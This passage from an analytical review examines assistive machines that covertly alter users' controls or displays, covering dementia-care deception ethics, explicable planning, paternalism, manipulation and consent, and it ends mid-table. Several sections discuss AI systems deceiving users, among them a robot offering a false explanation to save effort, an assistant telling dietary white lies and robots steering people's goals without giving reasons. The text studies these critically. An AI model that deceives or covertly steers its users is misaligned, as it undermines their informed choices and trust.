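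Some definitions of lying imply that nobody can lie to people with severe dementia. Donagan (1977) restricts lying to statements made to fully responsible and rational people, which excludes anyone mentally impaired by age or illness. Critics reply that this removes a moral problem by definition. Schermer (2007) argues in *Nothing but the Truth?* that people gradually lose the ability to be lied to as dementia destroys their ability to tell truth from falsehood. Until that ability is gone, most of the moral reasons against lying still apply, to a degree that depends on the person's capacities. Schermer concludes that lying is wrong on the face of it, but that a person's well-being can sometimes justify it.

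Hartman (2022), in *In defence of telling the truth to patients with dementia*, opposes arguments for deceiving people for their own good or out of compassion. He argues that carers should achieve the same goals in other ways and learn to give bad news as gently as possible. When a patient can no longer maintain her own standing as an adult who deserves respect, the people around her have to do it for her. The charity Alzheimers NZ, in *When someone asks for mum*, suggests that carers can show a different kind of respect by stepping into the person's reality for a while, which keeps alive relationships that still matter to her.

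### Distress and trust

Deception is common in dementia care. Kirtley and Williamson report that one panel member, a communication researcher, said 98 per cent of professional carers admit to using untruths regularly, but they do not present this as a finding of the inquiry. Turner, Eccles and colleagues (2017), in *The use of the truth and deception in dementia care*, describe deception as endemic in long-term care. But the general hospital staff they studied were reluctant either to tell the truth or to lie, and preferred to distract patients or leave the question to a colleague.

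In the inquiry's examples, untruths can preserve trust or damage it. When a woman accused her daughter of taking her shoes, the daughter knew that finding them and apologising for something she had not done would lead her mother to forgive her and relax, whereas arguing would damage the relationship. But people with paranoid beliefs often look for evidence that others are lying to them, and going along with their fears does not help them. Inconsistent answers can also do harm, such as when one carer says that a resident's mother is at work and another says that she has died. Untruths can be hard on carers too. One woman who always went along with her mother's beliefs said, "It denies everything that is true for you."

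These individual cases can't show how often an untruth reduces distress or how it affects trust over months. The panel also found a lack of solid research on artificial surroundings, but it still advised care homes to avoid what it called "environmental lies", such as painted shops. An imitation 1950s pub may mean nothing to someone who moved to Britain later, and stepping in and out of an imitation world could make a person more confused. Staff may also get mixed messages if their employer forbids lying but builds a fake bus stop.

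### How far the comparison holds

Dementia care, like assistance by altered input, leaves a mistaken belief in place and changes what surrounds it. Both work better when they suit the individual, so the panel's objection to the 1950s pub also applies to an assistant that uses one model of human error for everybody. Dementia violates the stationarity assumption because a person's sense of reality can change from hour to hour, and an answer that comforts her in the morning may upset her in the afternoon.

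Another case from the inquiry shows that carers can change what a person observes without presenting anything false, as the assistant did when it named only landmarks a user could find. A woman who heard the voices of "gangsters" often refused to get out of bed, and staff would gather outside her room to discuss what to do. The group resembled the gang of drug dealers who had lived above her and burned her out of her home years earlier. Staff began to enter one at a time and sit with her before asking her to do anything. Eventually the voices diminished, and she was able to stop her medication.

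The comparison with the exaggerated tilt fails because the aims differ. The tilt indicator leads a pilot to a true belief about her craft. The bus stop is meant to make the resident feel better, and it does this by supporting her false belief that a bus is coming. It would score badly under the method behind the tilt indicator because it moves her belief away from the truth.

The panel also preferred a small real shop to a painted one, since a resident who expects to buy something there can do so. Reinterpreted controls are closer to the real shop than to the imitation bus stop, which only delays the disappointment. A pilot who expects her craft to stop over the herd finds that it does. But she can also understand an explanation of what the assistant does, so the assistant's designers cannot justify not telling her by saying that the truth would confuse or distress her.

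## Accommodating the error or correcting the user

A designer who knows that a pilot misjudges momentum can either make the craft stop where she expects or help her learn that it drifts. Accommodating her error gives her good landings immediately, while correcting it takes time and attention but the benefit carries over when she flies a different craft. Researchers in automated planning have modeled a version of this choice mathematically, for a robot that can either behave as a person expects or explain why it won't.

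### Conforming or explaining

In this research, the person usually watches the robot rather than steering it. If her model of the robot's task is out of date, the robot's best plan may look foolish to her. The robot can then follow a worse plan that makes sense to her, which planning researchers call an *explicable* plan. Or it can follow its best plan and tell her enough to make that plan look sensible, which they call *model reconciliation*. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a change to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan the best one in that model too.

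Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the robot mix the two. It picks the plan and explanation that minimise

number of facts explained + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's cheapest plan)

The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must look best to the person after she hears the explanation. The weight α is the number of facts the robot would explain to save one unit of cost.

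In their demonstration, a robot has to take a photograph inside a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. Rubble has blocked the route she expects. The robot can clear some other rubble and take a route close to the expected one, in which case it needs to report only one blocked passage. Or it can take a much easier route through a collapsed wall, but then it must report three changes to the map.

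The same paper gives average costs for a set of such problems. The robot's cheapest plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts, compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one fact, and fully expected plans cost 16 and needed none. The averages come from different sets of problems, but treating them as three options for a single task shows what α does:

| α | Conform: 10.5α | Compromise: 1 + 3α | Explain: 2.5 | Best choice |
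|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 2.50 | Conform |
| 0.3 | 3.15 | 1.90 | 2.50 | Compromise |
| 1 | 10.50 | 4.00 | 2.50 | Explain |

Conforming is the best choice when α is below about 0.13, the compromise is best from there up to 0.5, and a full explanation is best above 0.5.

The formula covers a single task, which favours conforming. The robot loses efficiency every time it follows the plan the person expects, but it may have to explain a blocked passage only once. If the person remembers the explanation and the same facts matter in every task, then doing the task n times has the same effect as multiplying α by n. With α at 0.1, the robot should conform if it will do the task once, compromise if it will do it two to four times, and explain everything if it will do it six or more times. An assistant that works with the same person for years therefore has much more reason to correct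 her than one that meets her once.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the options on 27 people, who judged whether a robot's route was the best one and could ask for an explanation in exchange for a small deduction in points. People asked about a third of the time when the route was the best one on their own map, and more often when it wasn't. They asked about the compromise routes as often as about the robot's best routes, because both looked wrong on their map. The compromise therefore shortened the explanation but left people no less puzzled. The formula doesn't account for this because it includes only the burden on the robot, so the researchers recommend adding the effort a person spends understanding plans and explanations.

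The method also requires knowing what the person believes. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the original work on model reconciliation assumed this knowledge and then searched for a suitable change to the person's model. The search can be slow because every candidate change creates a new planning problem. With ten differences between the two models, one test problem about a robot bartender took more than an hour and a half. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) points out that even a person with the right facts may need help working out what they imply. For example, a pilot can know that her craft has momentum and still let go of the stick too late.

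The drawbacks are also different for the pilot. The watched robot has to follow a worse plan in order to conform, so the formula gives it a reason to explain. When an assistant makes a craft behave as its pilot expects, the landing usually gets better. The drawbacks of leaving her mistaken appear later or elsewhere, and a designer who measures only landings will not see them.

### When the shortest explanation is false

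The planning algorithm's explanations include only facts that the robot believes. Chakraborti and Kambhampati considered what would happen without this restriction. Their example is a rescuer whose winding route puzzles a teammate who has an old map. An honest explanation would have to list several piles of rubble, but the rescuer could instead explain the route with a single false statement that one particular door is blocked.

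In the formula, such a lie counts as one fact and lets the robot use its optimal plan, so its total is 1 for any α. With the averages above, the lie beats the honest explanation and the compromise at every positive α, and beats conforming when α is above about 0.1. No choice of α makes the robot honest, so its designers have to add honesty as a separate rule.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati described this and similar situations to 147 people in three groups. One group imagined lying to a human teammate, another judged a robot that lied to a human, and the last imagined lying to a robot. Many people clearly favoured misleading a teammate, and many clearly opposed it. The false explanation of the route had more supporters than opponents, and about 60 per cent accepted it when the teammate was a robot. But when participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, supporters outnumbered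 opponents only where the teammate was a robot. The study is therefore weak support for building such a system, because majority approval of lying to a human depended on the lie going undetected.

Participants also rated an equally short explanation that was true, that the left and right blocks are not connected in the upper part of the map. Only 15 per cent of those with a human teammate opposed it, although the rescuer had not reasoned that way when choosing the route. A designer tempted by a convenient falsehood can therefore look first for a simpler description that is true.

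The same technique can serve aims unrelated to explaining a plan. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make her eat healthily. The rescuer's lie at least hides nothing that would change the teammate's goals, but the dietary lie works by giving the user false reasons for a choice that is hers to make.

### Teaching by exaggeration

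An assistant can correct a person's model without words, by controlling what she experiences. Tian and colleagues use recordings of people learning to control a robot to estimate how each new observation changes a person's internal model, then plan the robot's actions to maximise

−(difference between her model and the real dynamics)² − (difference between the executed action and hers)²

The first term rewards teaching her and the second discourages interference. The robot carries out an average of her command and its own.

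A simplified example shows why such a robot exaggerates. Suppose a robot arm drifts by 10 millimetres with every movement, a new operator expects no drift, and each movement closes half the gap between what she expects and what she sees. On her own, she will expect 5 millimetres after one movement and 7.5 after two. If the robot makes the first drift 20 millimetres, she will correctly expect 10 after one movement. If it does so again, she will expect 15. If the robot weighted the two terms equally and planned for only one movement, it would add just 2 millimetres to the drift. If it planned for more movements, it would add more at the start, because an early correction helps her on every later movement.

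Ten people tried this with a real robot arm, steering it around four targets by moving a finger in front of a webcam. The researchers had programmed the arm to drift to one side, and the teaching robot began by exaggerating the drift. Participants' commands were closer to ideal with teaching than without it, F(1,19) = 12.94, p = .001. But they didn't feel that they controlled or understood the arm any better. Tian and colleagues suggest that sessions of about a minute were too short for people to notice. Better commands are only indirect evidence of learning, and participants never controlled the same drift afterwards without the teacher.

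Internal-to-real dynamics transfer would instead have cancelled as much of the drift as it could. The operator would have reached the targets more easily from the first minute but had little chance to learn how the arm really moves. The teaching robot makes the arm harder to control for a while so that she ends up with a better model of it. This makes it a poor choice for someone who will use the arm once, or whose early mistakes could hurt somebody.

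### Guiding people towards another goal

People can also be wrong about which goal to pursue. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who steers a robot arm towards one of two bottles while the robot has information that the other is a better choice. The robot estimates how willing she is to change her mind, moves towards the better bottle, and monitors her joystick input. If she follows, it raises its estimate and continues, but if she keeps steering towards her original choice, it gives in, because people lose trust in a robot that ignores them.

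The robot's rewards determine how long it insists. It earned 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 for each step of open disagreement. If the robot values later points as much as immediate ones, insisting with someone who never gives way stops being worthwhile after about three steps.

The experiment split 51 participants into three groups, and each person cleared the table three times. In the group with the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people steered towards the robot's bottle on the last attempt, although they had first chosen the other one. With the obedient robot, which helped people reach the bottle they wanted, 2 of 17 changed their choice at any point. People trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always went to its own bottle. Trust in the adaptive and obedient robots did not differ significantly, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate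 difference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar results in other tasks, with better team performance and comparable trust.

These results show that the robot influenced participants, but not that it improved their understanding. The researchers asked each participant to choose a bottle, then programmed the robot to treat the other one as better, to imitate a case in which, for example, one bottle is too heavy. The robot never gave a reason, yet more than half of the participants went along with it. They would presumably have done the same if the robot had been mistaken. The researchers had at least told them that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs.

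Tian and colleagues found in simulation that a robot can start changing people's goals without being told to. A simulated person wanted to put an object in a tray that was too full, and the robot's only aims were to use the right tray and to interfere as little as possible. Because the robot could predict that the person would learn, it pushed hard early on to change her mind and so had less to do later. The simulation assumed that the robot knew best. Tian and colleagues also warn that if the learning model leaves out a bias that people have, such as short-sightedness, the robot could influence them in unintended ways.

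### Three meanings of autonomy

Both sides of this debate can claim to respect the user's autonomy, because the word has several meanings. It can mean that she gets the result she intended, that the machine follows her instructions, or that she decides with an accurate understanding of her situation. Each kind of help affects these differently:

| Kind of help | Intended result | Instructions followed | Accurate understanding |
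|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what her actions produce | More likely | Less often | Her error about the machine remains |
| Exaggerating a display | More likely | As before | Better about the craft, perhaps worse about the display |
| Explaining | More likely if she can use the explanation | As before | Better |
| Exaggerating errors to teach | Less likely at first, then more likely | Less often at first | Better |
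| Steering her to another goal | Her intention itself may change | Less often while the robot insists | No better without a reason |

The pilot whose assistant brakes for her gets the result she intended. But the assistant overrode her instruction to go forward, and she still misjudges momentum. That misjudgment can harm her later, when she decides whether to borrow a craft without an assistant, whether to fly near a cliff when the assistant is faulty, or whether she needs lessons.

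The best defence of accommodating the pilot is that nobody understands all the machines they use. A driver with power steering doesn't know how hard the wheels would be to turn without it, and few people would say that this makes her less autonomous. The pilot is in much the same position if her assistant is as reliable as the engine. But the assistant, unlike the engine, also has to infer correctly what she expects.

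### Mill's unsafe bridge

*Paternalism* (Suber, 1999) defines paternalism as acting for another person's good without that person's consent, and describes its means as coercive. A hidden correction to a control uses no force, but it fits the definition if the user never agreed to it. John Stuart Mill, the classic opponent of paternalism, held that society may interfere with an adult's liberty only to protect others, never merely for the adult's own good. Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from this principle.

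Mill made an exception for a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody present can explain the danger. *Soft paternalism* permits holding him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist has to let him. *Hard paternalism* sometimes permits stopping him even then. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, reports that Joel Feinberg reached the soft conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary or the intervention is temporary.

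The pilot resembles the man at the bridge, since she doesn't know that her craft will drift and doesn't want to overshoot. Soft paternalism therefore supports braking for her on the first flight, but it gives much less support to doing so every day without telling her. Someone who diverted the man to another crossing each morning without mentioning the damage could not claim on the second morning that there had been no time to warn him.

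If any false belief makes a choice nonvoluntary, soft paternalism would let an assistant override almost anything, because most choices rest on some false belief. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* narrows this permission by distinguishing judgments that are mistaken by a person's own standards from those that are mistaken only by somebody else's. The pilot who overshoots has failed by her own standard, while a person who spends money on travel instead of saving it may have failed only by her bank's. But Ben-Moshe counts the standards of a person's "true" or "ideal" self as her own, so a designer could still claim that a wiser version of the traveler would want to save. A safer test is whether the actual user accepts the correction when someone explains it to her.

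Hard paternalism would let an assistant slow down a pilot who understands the danger and wants to fly fast anyway. Dworkin argues that Mill's appeal to good consequences creates only a presumption against such interference, and that even the value of free choice leaves room for some of it. He reasons that sensible people know they are sometimes weak or careless, so they might agree in advance to limited restrictions as a kind of insurance. His model is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope quotes the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who likewise hold that concern for a person's good can sometimes justify restricting choices she makes autonomously.

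Opponents reply that people usually know their own lives better than officials or engineers do, and that they develop by making choices, including bad ones. The second argument counts especially against accommodation, which hides the results of a user's errors from her. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, adds that a policy of permitting paternalism may do more harm than good in the long run, and that on some views it violates a right to autonomy even when the results are good.

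Dworkin places the burden of proof on the authorities and says that if they can achieve the same end without restricting liberty, they must do so even at greater expense. By that standard, a designer who could explain a machine's behaviour to its user needs a better reason for secretly altering that behaviour than saving money.

### Influence the user cannot see

An assistant can leave every option open and still interfere with how a person decides. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that undermines someone's power to decide for herself, typically by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. They call an influence hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

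On this account, the exaggerated tilt indicator is uncomfortably close to manipulation, because the player doesn't know about the exaggeration and it works by using a bias in how she reads angles. It does not obviously undermine her power to decide, though, since she ends up with a better idea of the tilt and chooses for herself what to do. Changing what her actions produce, by contrast, affects the result of her decision more than the decision itself. But it can still influence her next decision, which depends on what she saw happen.

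Critics doubt that secrecy is what makes manipulation wrong. A relative who says "after all I've done for you" is manipulating someone openly, and plenty of hidden influence is harmless, such as lighting that makes a staircase easier to judge. The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulators are *careless*, in that they want their influence to work but don't care whether it shows the person the reasons she really has. On this view, the tilt indicator would not be manipulative, because its designers choose every reading to show the user the truth. An app that exaggerated a danger to keep her using it would be manipulative even if its makers disclosed the exaggeration.

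Klenk's account describes the designer's fault better, but the user cannot apply it by herself because she cannot tell a careful hidden adjustment from a careless one. Secrecy therefore matters even when nothing is wrong, because it prevents her from checking. If Susser and his co-authors are right about what counts as hidden, designers don't have to interrupt her at every adjustment, as long as they make it easy for her to find out about the adjustments.

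### What consent can cover

Designers can ask for agreement in advance, disclose what the assistant does, provide an off switch, and limit how much the assistant may change. How well these measures protect the user, and what drawbacks they have, depends on who the user is. The user might be a man with a tremor who eats with a spoon that cancels the shaking, a learner whose car corrects her steering, or a woman who uses a banking app to decide how much to save.

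Asking for agreement in advance protects a person's choice about whether to accept help. The man with the tremor knows that his hand shakes and that he doesn't want it to, so he understands nearly everything he is agreeing to. He may overlook only that a steady spoon could hide a worsening tremor from him and his doctor. The manufacturer could prevent this by recording the unfiltered movement. The learner is in a weaker position because she can't yet judge how much of the driving will be hers. Her agreement should specify when the help will be reduced, even though this will make some lessons clumsy.

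The woman with the app would learn very little from a request to "adjust figures in your interest". Chakraborti and Kambhampati doubt whether people will be able to consent to being deceived by a machine, and compare the problem with medicine. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), the court held an English surgeon liable for failing to mention a 1 to 2 per cent risk of paralysis, and the patient did not have to prove that she would never have had the operation. If courts reasoned the same way about assistants, a designer could not excuse concealment by saying that most users would have agreed to it.

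Telling people about an adjustment protects their understanding but can spoil the effect. Suppose a pilot's craft would coast for 10 metres after she releases the stick, but she expects it to stop at once, so the assistant makes it do so. If someone truthfully tells her that she underestimates momentum but doesn't mention the adjustment, she may release the stick 10 metres early, and the craft will stop 10 metres short. If someone instead tells her that the assistant stops the craft whenever she lets go, she can fly exactly as before.

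The spoon works whatever its user believes, so he loses nothing by being told what it does. The learner needs to know when the car has corrected her, or she will mistake its corrections for her own skill. A list of corrections after the drive would tell her this without distracting her in the middle of a bend, as a warning light would.

Telling the woman with the app that a figure had been adjusted would make it useless to her. Suppose she puts £1,000 into an account that pays 5 per cent a year, and she forgets that interest earns interest. After 30 years she will have about £4,320, but she expects £2,500. If the app displayed a rate of 11.1 per cent, her faulty arithmetic would give her the right total. But the false rate would also make her expect about £2,110 after ten years, when the true figure is £1,630, and would make a loan at 8 per cent appear to charge less than her savings earn.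 The app can avoid these problems by displaying the final balance in pounds, which is true and needs no arithmetic.

An off switch lets people withdraw their agreement and have their own instructions followed. If the man with the spoon turns off the help, he may spill some soup. The consequences may be much worse for the learner, because turning off the help at speed would leave her controlling a car she has never really driven herself. She should be able to turn it off when parked, or reduce it gradually with an instructor beside her. The woman with the app loses almost nothing by seeing unadjusted figures, so she should always be able to see them with one tap. A switch is no use to people who don't know there is anything to turn off. Pilots of the 737 MAX were in much the same position because the manual omitted MCAS.

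Limiting the size of the assistant's corrections protects people from its mistakes, but also limits how much it can help. If the bowl of the spoon can move only one centimetre relative to the handle, a faulty sensor can't send it across the table, but the spoon also can't cancel a larger tremor. If the car can correct the steering by only a few degrees, the learner can overpower it, but the same limit restricts its help in a bad skid, when she needs it most.

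Small alterations can have large effects when money is involved. If the app overstated the interest rate by one percentage point and the woman compounded it correctly, she would expect about £5,740 after 30 years, a third more than she would really have. Her bank would protect her better by limiting the kind of change the app may make. It could let the app choose which true figure she sees first, but forbid it to alter the figures.

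## Testing whether the assistance helps

Designers should know what an altered display or control will do for a pilot before they ask her to accept it. She may land better with help because she judges the tilt more accurately, because the craft has become slower, or because she has had more practice. She may feel more in control in all three cases, so a test needs to measure separately her results, her beliefs, her feeling of control, and any benefit that remains after the help stops.

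### Four measures that can disagree

| Measure | How to take it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Count successful landings with and without help | Practice, or a slower craft |
| Beliefs | Stop the flight, hide the screen, and ask how far the craft is tilted or where it will come to rest | A way of answering that the same bias distorts |
| Feeling of control | Ask for ratings of statements such as "My intended actions were carried out" | People may credit themselves with good results |
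| Lasting benefit | Count landings without help a week later, next to those of people who never had help | Comparing her only with her own first attempts |

Beliefs are the hardest of these to measure. Suppose a pilot perceives every pointer at half its real angle, so that when the indicator shows 20 degrees she believes the tilt is 10. If researchers ask her to set a second pointer to match the tilt, she will set it to 20, because that looks like 10 to her. They would wrongly conclude that she believed the tilt was 20. They could instead ask her to tilt a model craft by hand without looking at it, after checking how accurately she can do this.

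Pilots should be asked each question about the craft's motion twice, once for the assistant on and once for it off, because an assisted pilot may know where the craft will stop with the assistant on but not with it off.

Assistance can improve one measure while worsening another. In Aronson and Short's *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024), people playing a computer game scored highest when a program did all the steering, but they also felt least in control in those sessions. In the lunar-lander study of internal-to-real dynamics transfer, by contrast, players felt that they understood the game's physics better while the assistant was altering what their key presses did. They also felt that they had improved, but nobody tested whether they had become better at flying without help.

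### What the existing studies can support

The two main user studies by Reddy and colleagues, on transfer and on assistive state estimation, each had only 12 participants, most of them young men. The same 12 people did all four display tasks, so those four results come from one small sample.

A study that tests 12 people with and without help has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit only if the average benefit is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the benefit across people. The gains in the transfer study were so large that the small sample didn't matter much for detecting them. But 12 people are too few to show reliably who is harmed. If an assistant made one person in ten perform worse, a study of this size would have a 28 per cent chance of including no such person.

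Young adults who volunteer for a video game may also learn an unfamiliar control faster than the older or disabled people who might use an assistive robot. Crashing in a game has no real consequences, so players can experiment in ways that pilots wouldn't. The sessions were short. In the tilt-indicator task, each attempt lasted at most ten seconds, so ten assisted attempts came to less than two minutes of flying, which is too little to show much about how people adapt or whether they lose skill.

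In the two display tasks where the help always came last, practice could also explain any improvement. The transfer study avoided this problem by using data from earlier participants, but that leaves no data for the first participant and bases later participants' help on more data. A control group that makes the same number of attempts without help would be simpler. Researchers could then subtract the control group's improvement from the assisted group's.

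The transfer study produced some evidence about lasting effects. Because the researchers varied the order, some participants played without help after 45 assisted attempts, and others played without help first. Comparing the two groups' unassisted scores would show whether assistance helped or hindered learning. Reddy and colleagues do not report this comparison, and with about six people in each group it would reveal only a large difference.

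Some later work has better comparisons but no more participants. The cursor experiment in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* also had 12 participants, who tried five conditions, including the copilot that Reddy and colleagues built in 2018 and a version in which participants set the amount of help themselves. Comparing a method with other kinds of help is more informative than comparing it with no help, since almost any stabiliser makes a difficult game easier.

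The study of displays measured beliefs only in simulated users, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that future experiments should measure them more directly in people.

### When users notice the assistant

Besides the stationarity assumption, that the user's internal model stays the same, many shared-control systems assume that a person will move the joystick just as she would without help. Both assumptions are convenient because an assistant can then learn about a user once, or interpret her input as if she were controlling the machine without assistance. But she can see that the machine doesn't respond as she expected, and people normally learn to control things from this kind of feedback.

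Aronson and Short tested the assumption about behaviour in two experiments. Both used an assistant that inferred the user's goal and then blended her command with its own:

executed command = γ × user's command + (1 − γ) × assistant's command

In the first experiment, 24 people, most of them students, used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into moving bubbles. The ball could cross the window in under a second, which made it hard to control. Each person played for a minute with γ at 1 (direct control), 0.5 (assistance) and 0 (*guided autonomy*, in which the player's input affected only the program's guess about her goal). The order varied between participants.

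The more help people had, the more bubbles they popped. They also described different strategies, which the researchers sorted into themes. The table gives the number of participants, out of 24, who mentioned each of five themes:

| Strategy or experience | Direct control | Assistance | Guided autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the ball actively | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
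| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving as little input as possible | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With partial assistance, many players said they aimed at a cluster of bubbles and left the fine steering to the program. Their key presses were consistent with this, since they changed direction less as help increased. This is good evidence against the assumption, because the same people played the same game under every condition and their input changed with the help. It also shows that a better score may partly reflect the user's skill at exploiting the assistant.

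The second experiment tested assistance that worked against the user. Thirty people in a public walkway used a joystick to lower a robot arm onto one of two cups of sweets, while the assistance pulled the arm towards three points where there was no cup. In the first four attempts, with γ at 0.5 and no practice period beforehand, they picked up a cup 35 per cent of the time. The researchers then made the task easier for people who had done badly and harder for those who had done well. Everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. To measure learning, the researchers compared the first two attempts at each difficulty with the last two. On average, people succeeded 0.3 times more often in the later attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.56.

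Aronson and Short conclude that people must have adapted to the false help, but the evidence for this is weaker than in the first experiment. Someone who steers by sight will push back when the arm drifts, even if her way of controlling it hasn't changed. The improvement could also come from ordinary practice with an unfamiliar robot, since nobody used the arm without the interference. The easier setting, where people succeeded 95 per cent of the time, weakened the interference but also halved the arm's speed. Aronson and Short describe the experiment as showing that people can override conflicting assistance, rather than measuring precisely how they adapt.

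Several participants said they looked for positions where the arm would stay still, and one reported first moving the joystick around to see how the arm responded. A goal-inference system could mistake such a test movement for a sign of what the user wants.

Aronson and Short propose that designers treat the assistance as part of the machine that the user is learning to control. A predictable assistant may then be more useful than a cleverer one that she cannot understand. Their follow-up, *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, applies this idea to assistants that act only on an estimate of the user's goal. When a robot arm with this kind of assistance moves through open space, her input shifts a hidden target point somewhere among the possible goals, and the arm moves to that point. They compare this to driving a car whose speed the driver can change only through cruise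 control. This indirect control may explain why people remain dissatisfied with assistance that improves their results.

The follow-up also suggests a remedy for the delay when a user changes her mind, which is to make the assistant gradually forget old evidence:

new evidence total = k × old evidence total + latest evidence

Here k is between 0 and 1, and the evidence is the logarithm of the odds. In the earlier example of the apple and the bread, the user needed 20 movements to bring the odds back to even. If k is 0.8, the odds for the apple never exceed 32 to 1, and four movements towards the bread make it the more likely goal.

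Another approach is to model how the user learns, as Tian and colleagues did for their teaching robot:

next internal model = f(initial model, everything she has seen and done so far)

The rule f is hard to estimate because every change in the user's internal model gives her a new policy, so they assume linear motion and quadratic rewards. They also assume that the user ignores the robot's actions when she plans. Users like those in the bubble game, who work out what the program is doing and leave part of the task to it, do not fit this assumption.

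*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) has the robot estimate the user's behaviour as it changes during the interaction, instead of assuming that she follows one fixed, optimal policy. But even if the robot keeps updating its estimate, it can still lag behind changes in her behaviour.

### A pilot who learns to read the display

Suppose a craft is tilted by 10 degrees on every flight, and the pilot at first perceives half of what the indicator shows. The assistant doubles the reading to 20, so she correctly believes that the tilt is 10. Between flights she practises on another craft, which has an accurate indicator and no assistant. Each practice session halves her misreading, and the improvement carries over to the assisted craft.

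The table uses illustrative numbers to compare an accurate indicator with two assistants. One always doubles the reading. The other measures how she read the indicator on each flight and uses the result on the next one.

| Flight | Share of the displayed tilt she perceives | Her belief with an accurate indicator | With constant doubling | With an updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0° | 10.0° | 10.0° |
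| 2 | 75% | 7.5° | 15.0° | 15.0° |
| 3 | 88% | 8.8° | 17.5° | 11.7° |
| 4 | 94% | 9.4° | 18.8° | 10.7° |
| 5 | 97% | 9.7° | 19.4° | 10.3° |

By the fifth flight, the pilot whose assistant always doubles the displayed tilt reads indicators almost perfectly, so she thinks the craft is tilted almost twice as far as it is. She will fire the thruster too long and tip it the other way. A test that ended after one flight would have found no difference between the assistants.

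Updating the assistant removes most of the error, but from the second flight onwards even the updated assistant does slightly worse than an accurate indicator, because it always exaggerates to suit the pilot as she was one flight earlier. When a user is learning quickly, it may be best to phase out the alteration.

A different problem can arise if the pilot and the assistant learn from the same flights. Suppose the indicator is accurate at first, but she halves the reading and believes that a 10-degree tilt is 5 degrees. She realises her mistake and takes the next reading at face value, but the assistant has also noticed the mistake and doubles that reading, so she believes the tilt is 20 degrees. If she then goes back to halving and the assistant goes back to an accurate display, she will believe 5 again, and the two can alternate like this indefinitely.

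If the user and the assistant each made half the correction instead, multiplying by about 1.4 rather than 2, the user's next belief would be exactly right. But an assistant can't count on the user to make her half, so it is safer for it to change slowly or tell her when it changes.

### After-effects

Prism glasses are the standard way to study what happens when people adapt to an altered view and the alteration then ends. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* (Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea, 2018) describes the usual experiment. People point at targets normally, then put on glasses that shift everything they see, for example by 10 degrees to the right. At first they point too far to the right, but they see their errors and correct them. When they take the glasses off, they point too far to the left.

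The traditional explanation involves two processes. One is a quick strategic correction, as when a rifleman with a misaligned sight aims to one side of the target. The other is a slower realignment of vision with the sense of where the body is, which is like fixing the sight. The slow process causes most of the after-effect. Petitet and colleagues think this account lacks precision and favour mathematical models of how people learn from error. If the distinction applies to assistive displays, a pilot who is told that the exaggeration has ended could drop a deliberate correction at once, but an automatic one would take longer to fade.

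After-effects can be large. *Visuomotor adaptation needs a validation of prediction error by feedback error* measured an after-effect equal to 33.5 per cent of a 14-degree shift, and 43 per cent in the first few attempts. It appeared only when people had seen how far they missed the target. *On the Mechanics of Immediate Corrections and Aftereffects in Prism Adaptation* found after-effects of 28 to 37 per cent, which shrank as people kept pointing. After-effects can also persist when people switch to another activity. In *Prism adaptation does not alter configural processing of faces*, people took off the prism glasses and then did a task with pictures of faces. At the end of that task, one group retained about three quarters of the shift in their pointing and the other retained 85 per cent.

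An average over a long unassisted session could hide an after-effect that matters in the first minute. Prism researchers often prevent people from seeing where they point during the test, because people who see their errors relearn. Researchers could similarly ask a pilot to judge the tilt several times before she sees how the craft responds.

People adapt to prisms because the prisms make them miss, but a well-fitted assistant removes errors and so gives the user less reason to adapt. When the assistance stops, her old mistakes should return. If she does worse than she did before the assistance, she has probably adapted to the assisted machine. If she does better, she has learned something useful, but only a comparison with unassisted practice can show whether she learned it from the assistance.

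### Loss of skill and loss of effort

Sessions of a few minutes can show that people get better at using an assisted machine, but not whether months of assistance erode a skill. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), which tested a robotic hand that a person and a program control together, the average time to finish the tasks fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. This skill at working with the program may be of little use without the program. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) aims instead to build skill that people can use without assistance, and uses shared control to estimate which parts of a task a learner would gain most from practising.

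Help can also change how much effort people put into finding things out, even if their abilities stay the same. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse a perfectly rational person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to gather. Gathering information takes effort, which they measure by how much the information reduces her uncertainty. They find that good advice can make her final decisions worse.

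In their example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. Not treating is always worth 0:

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
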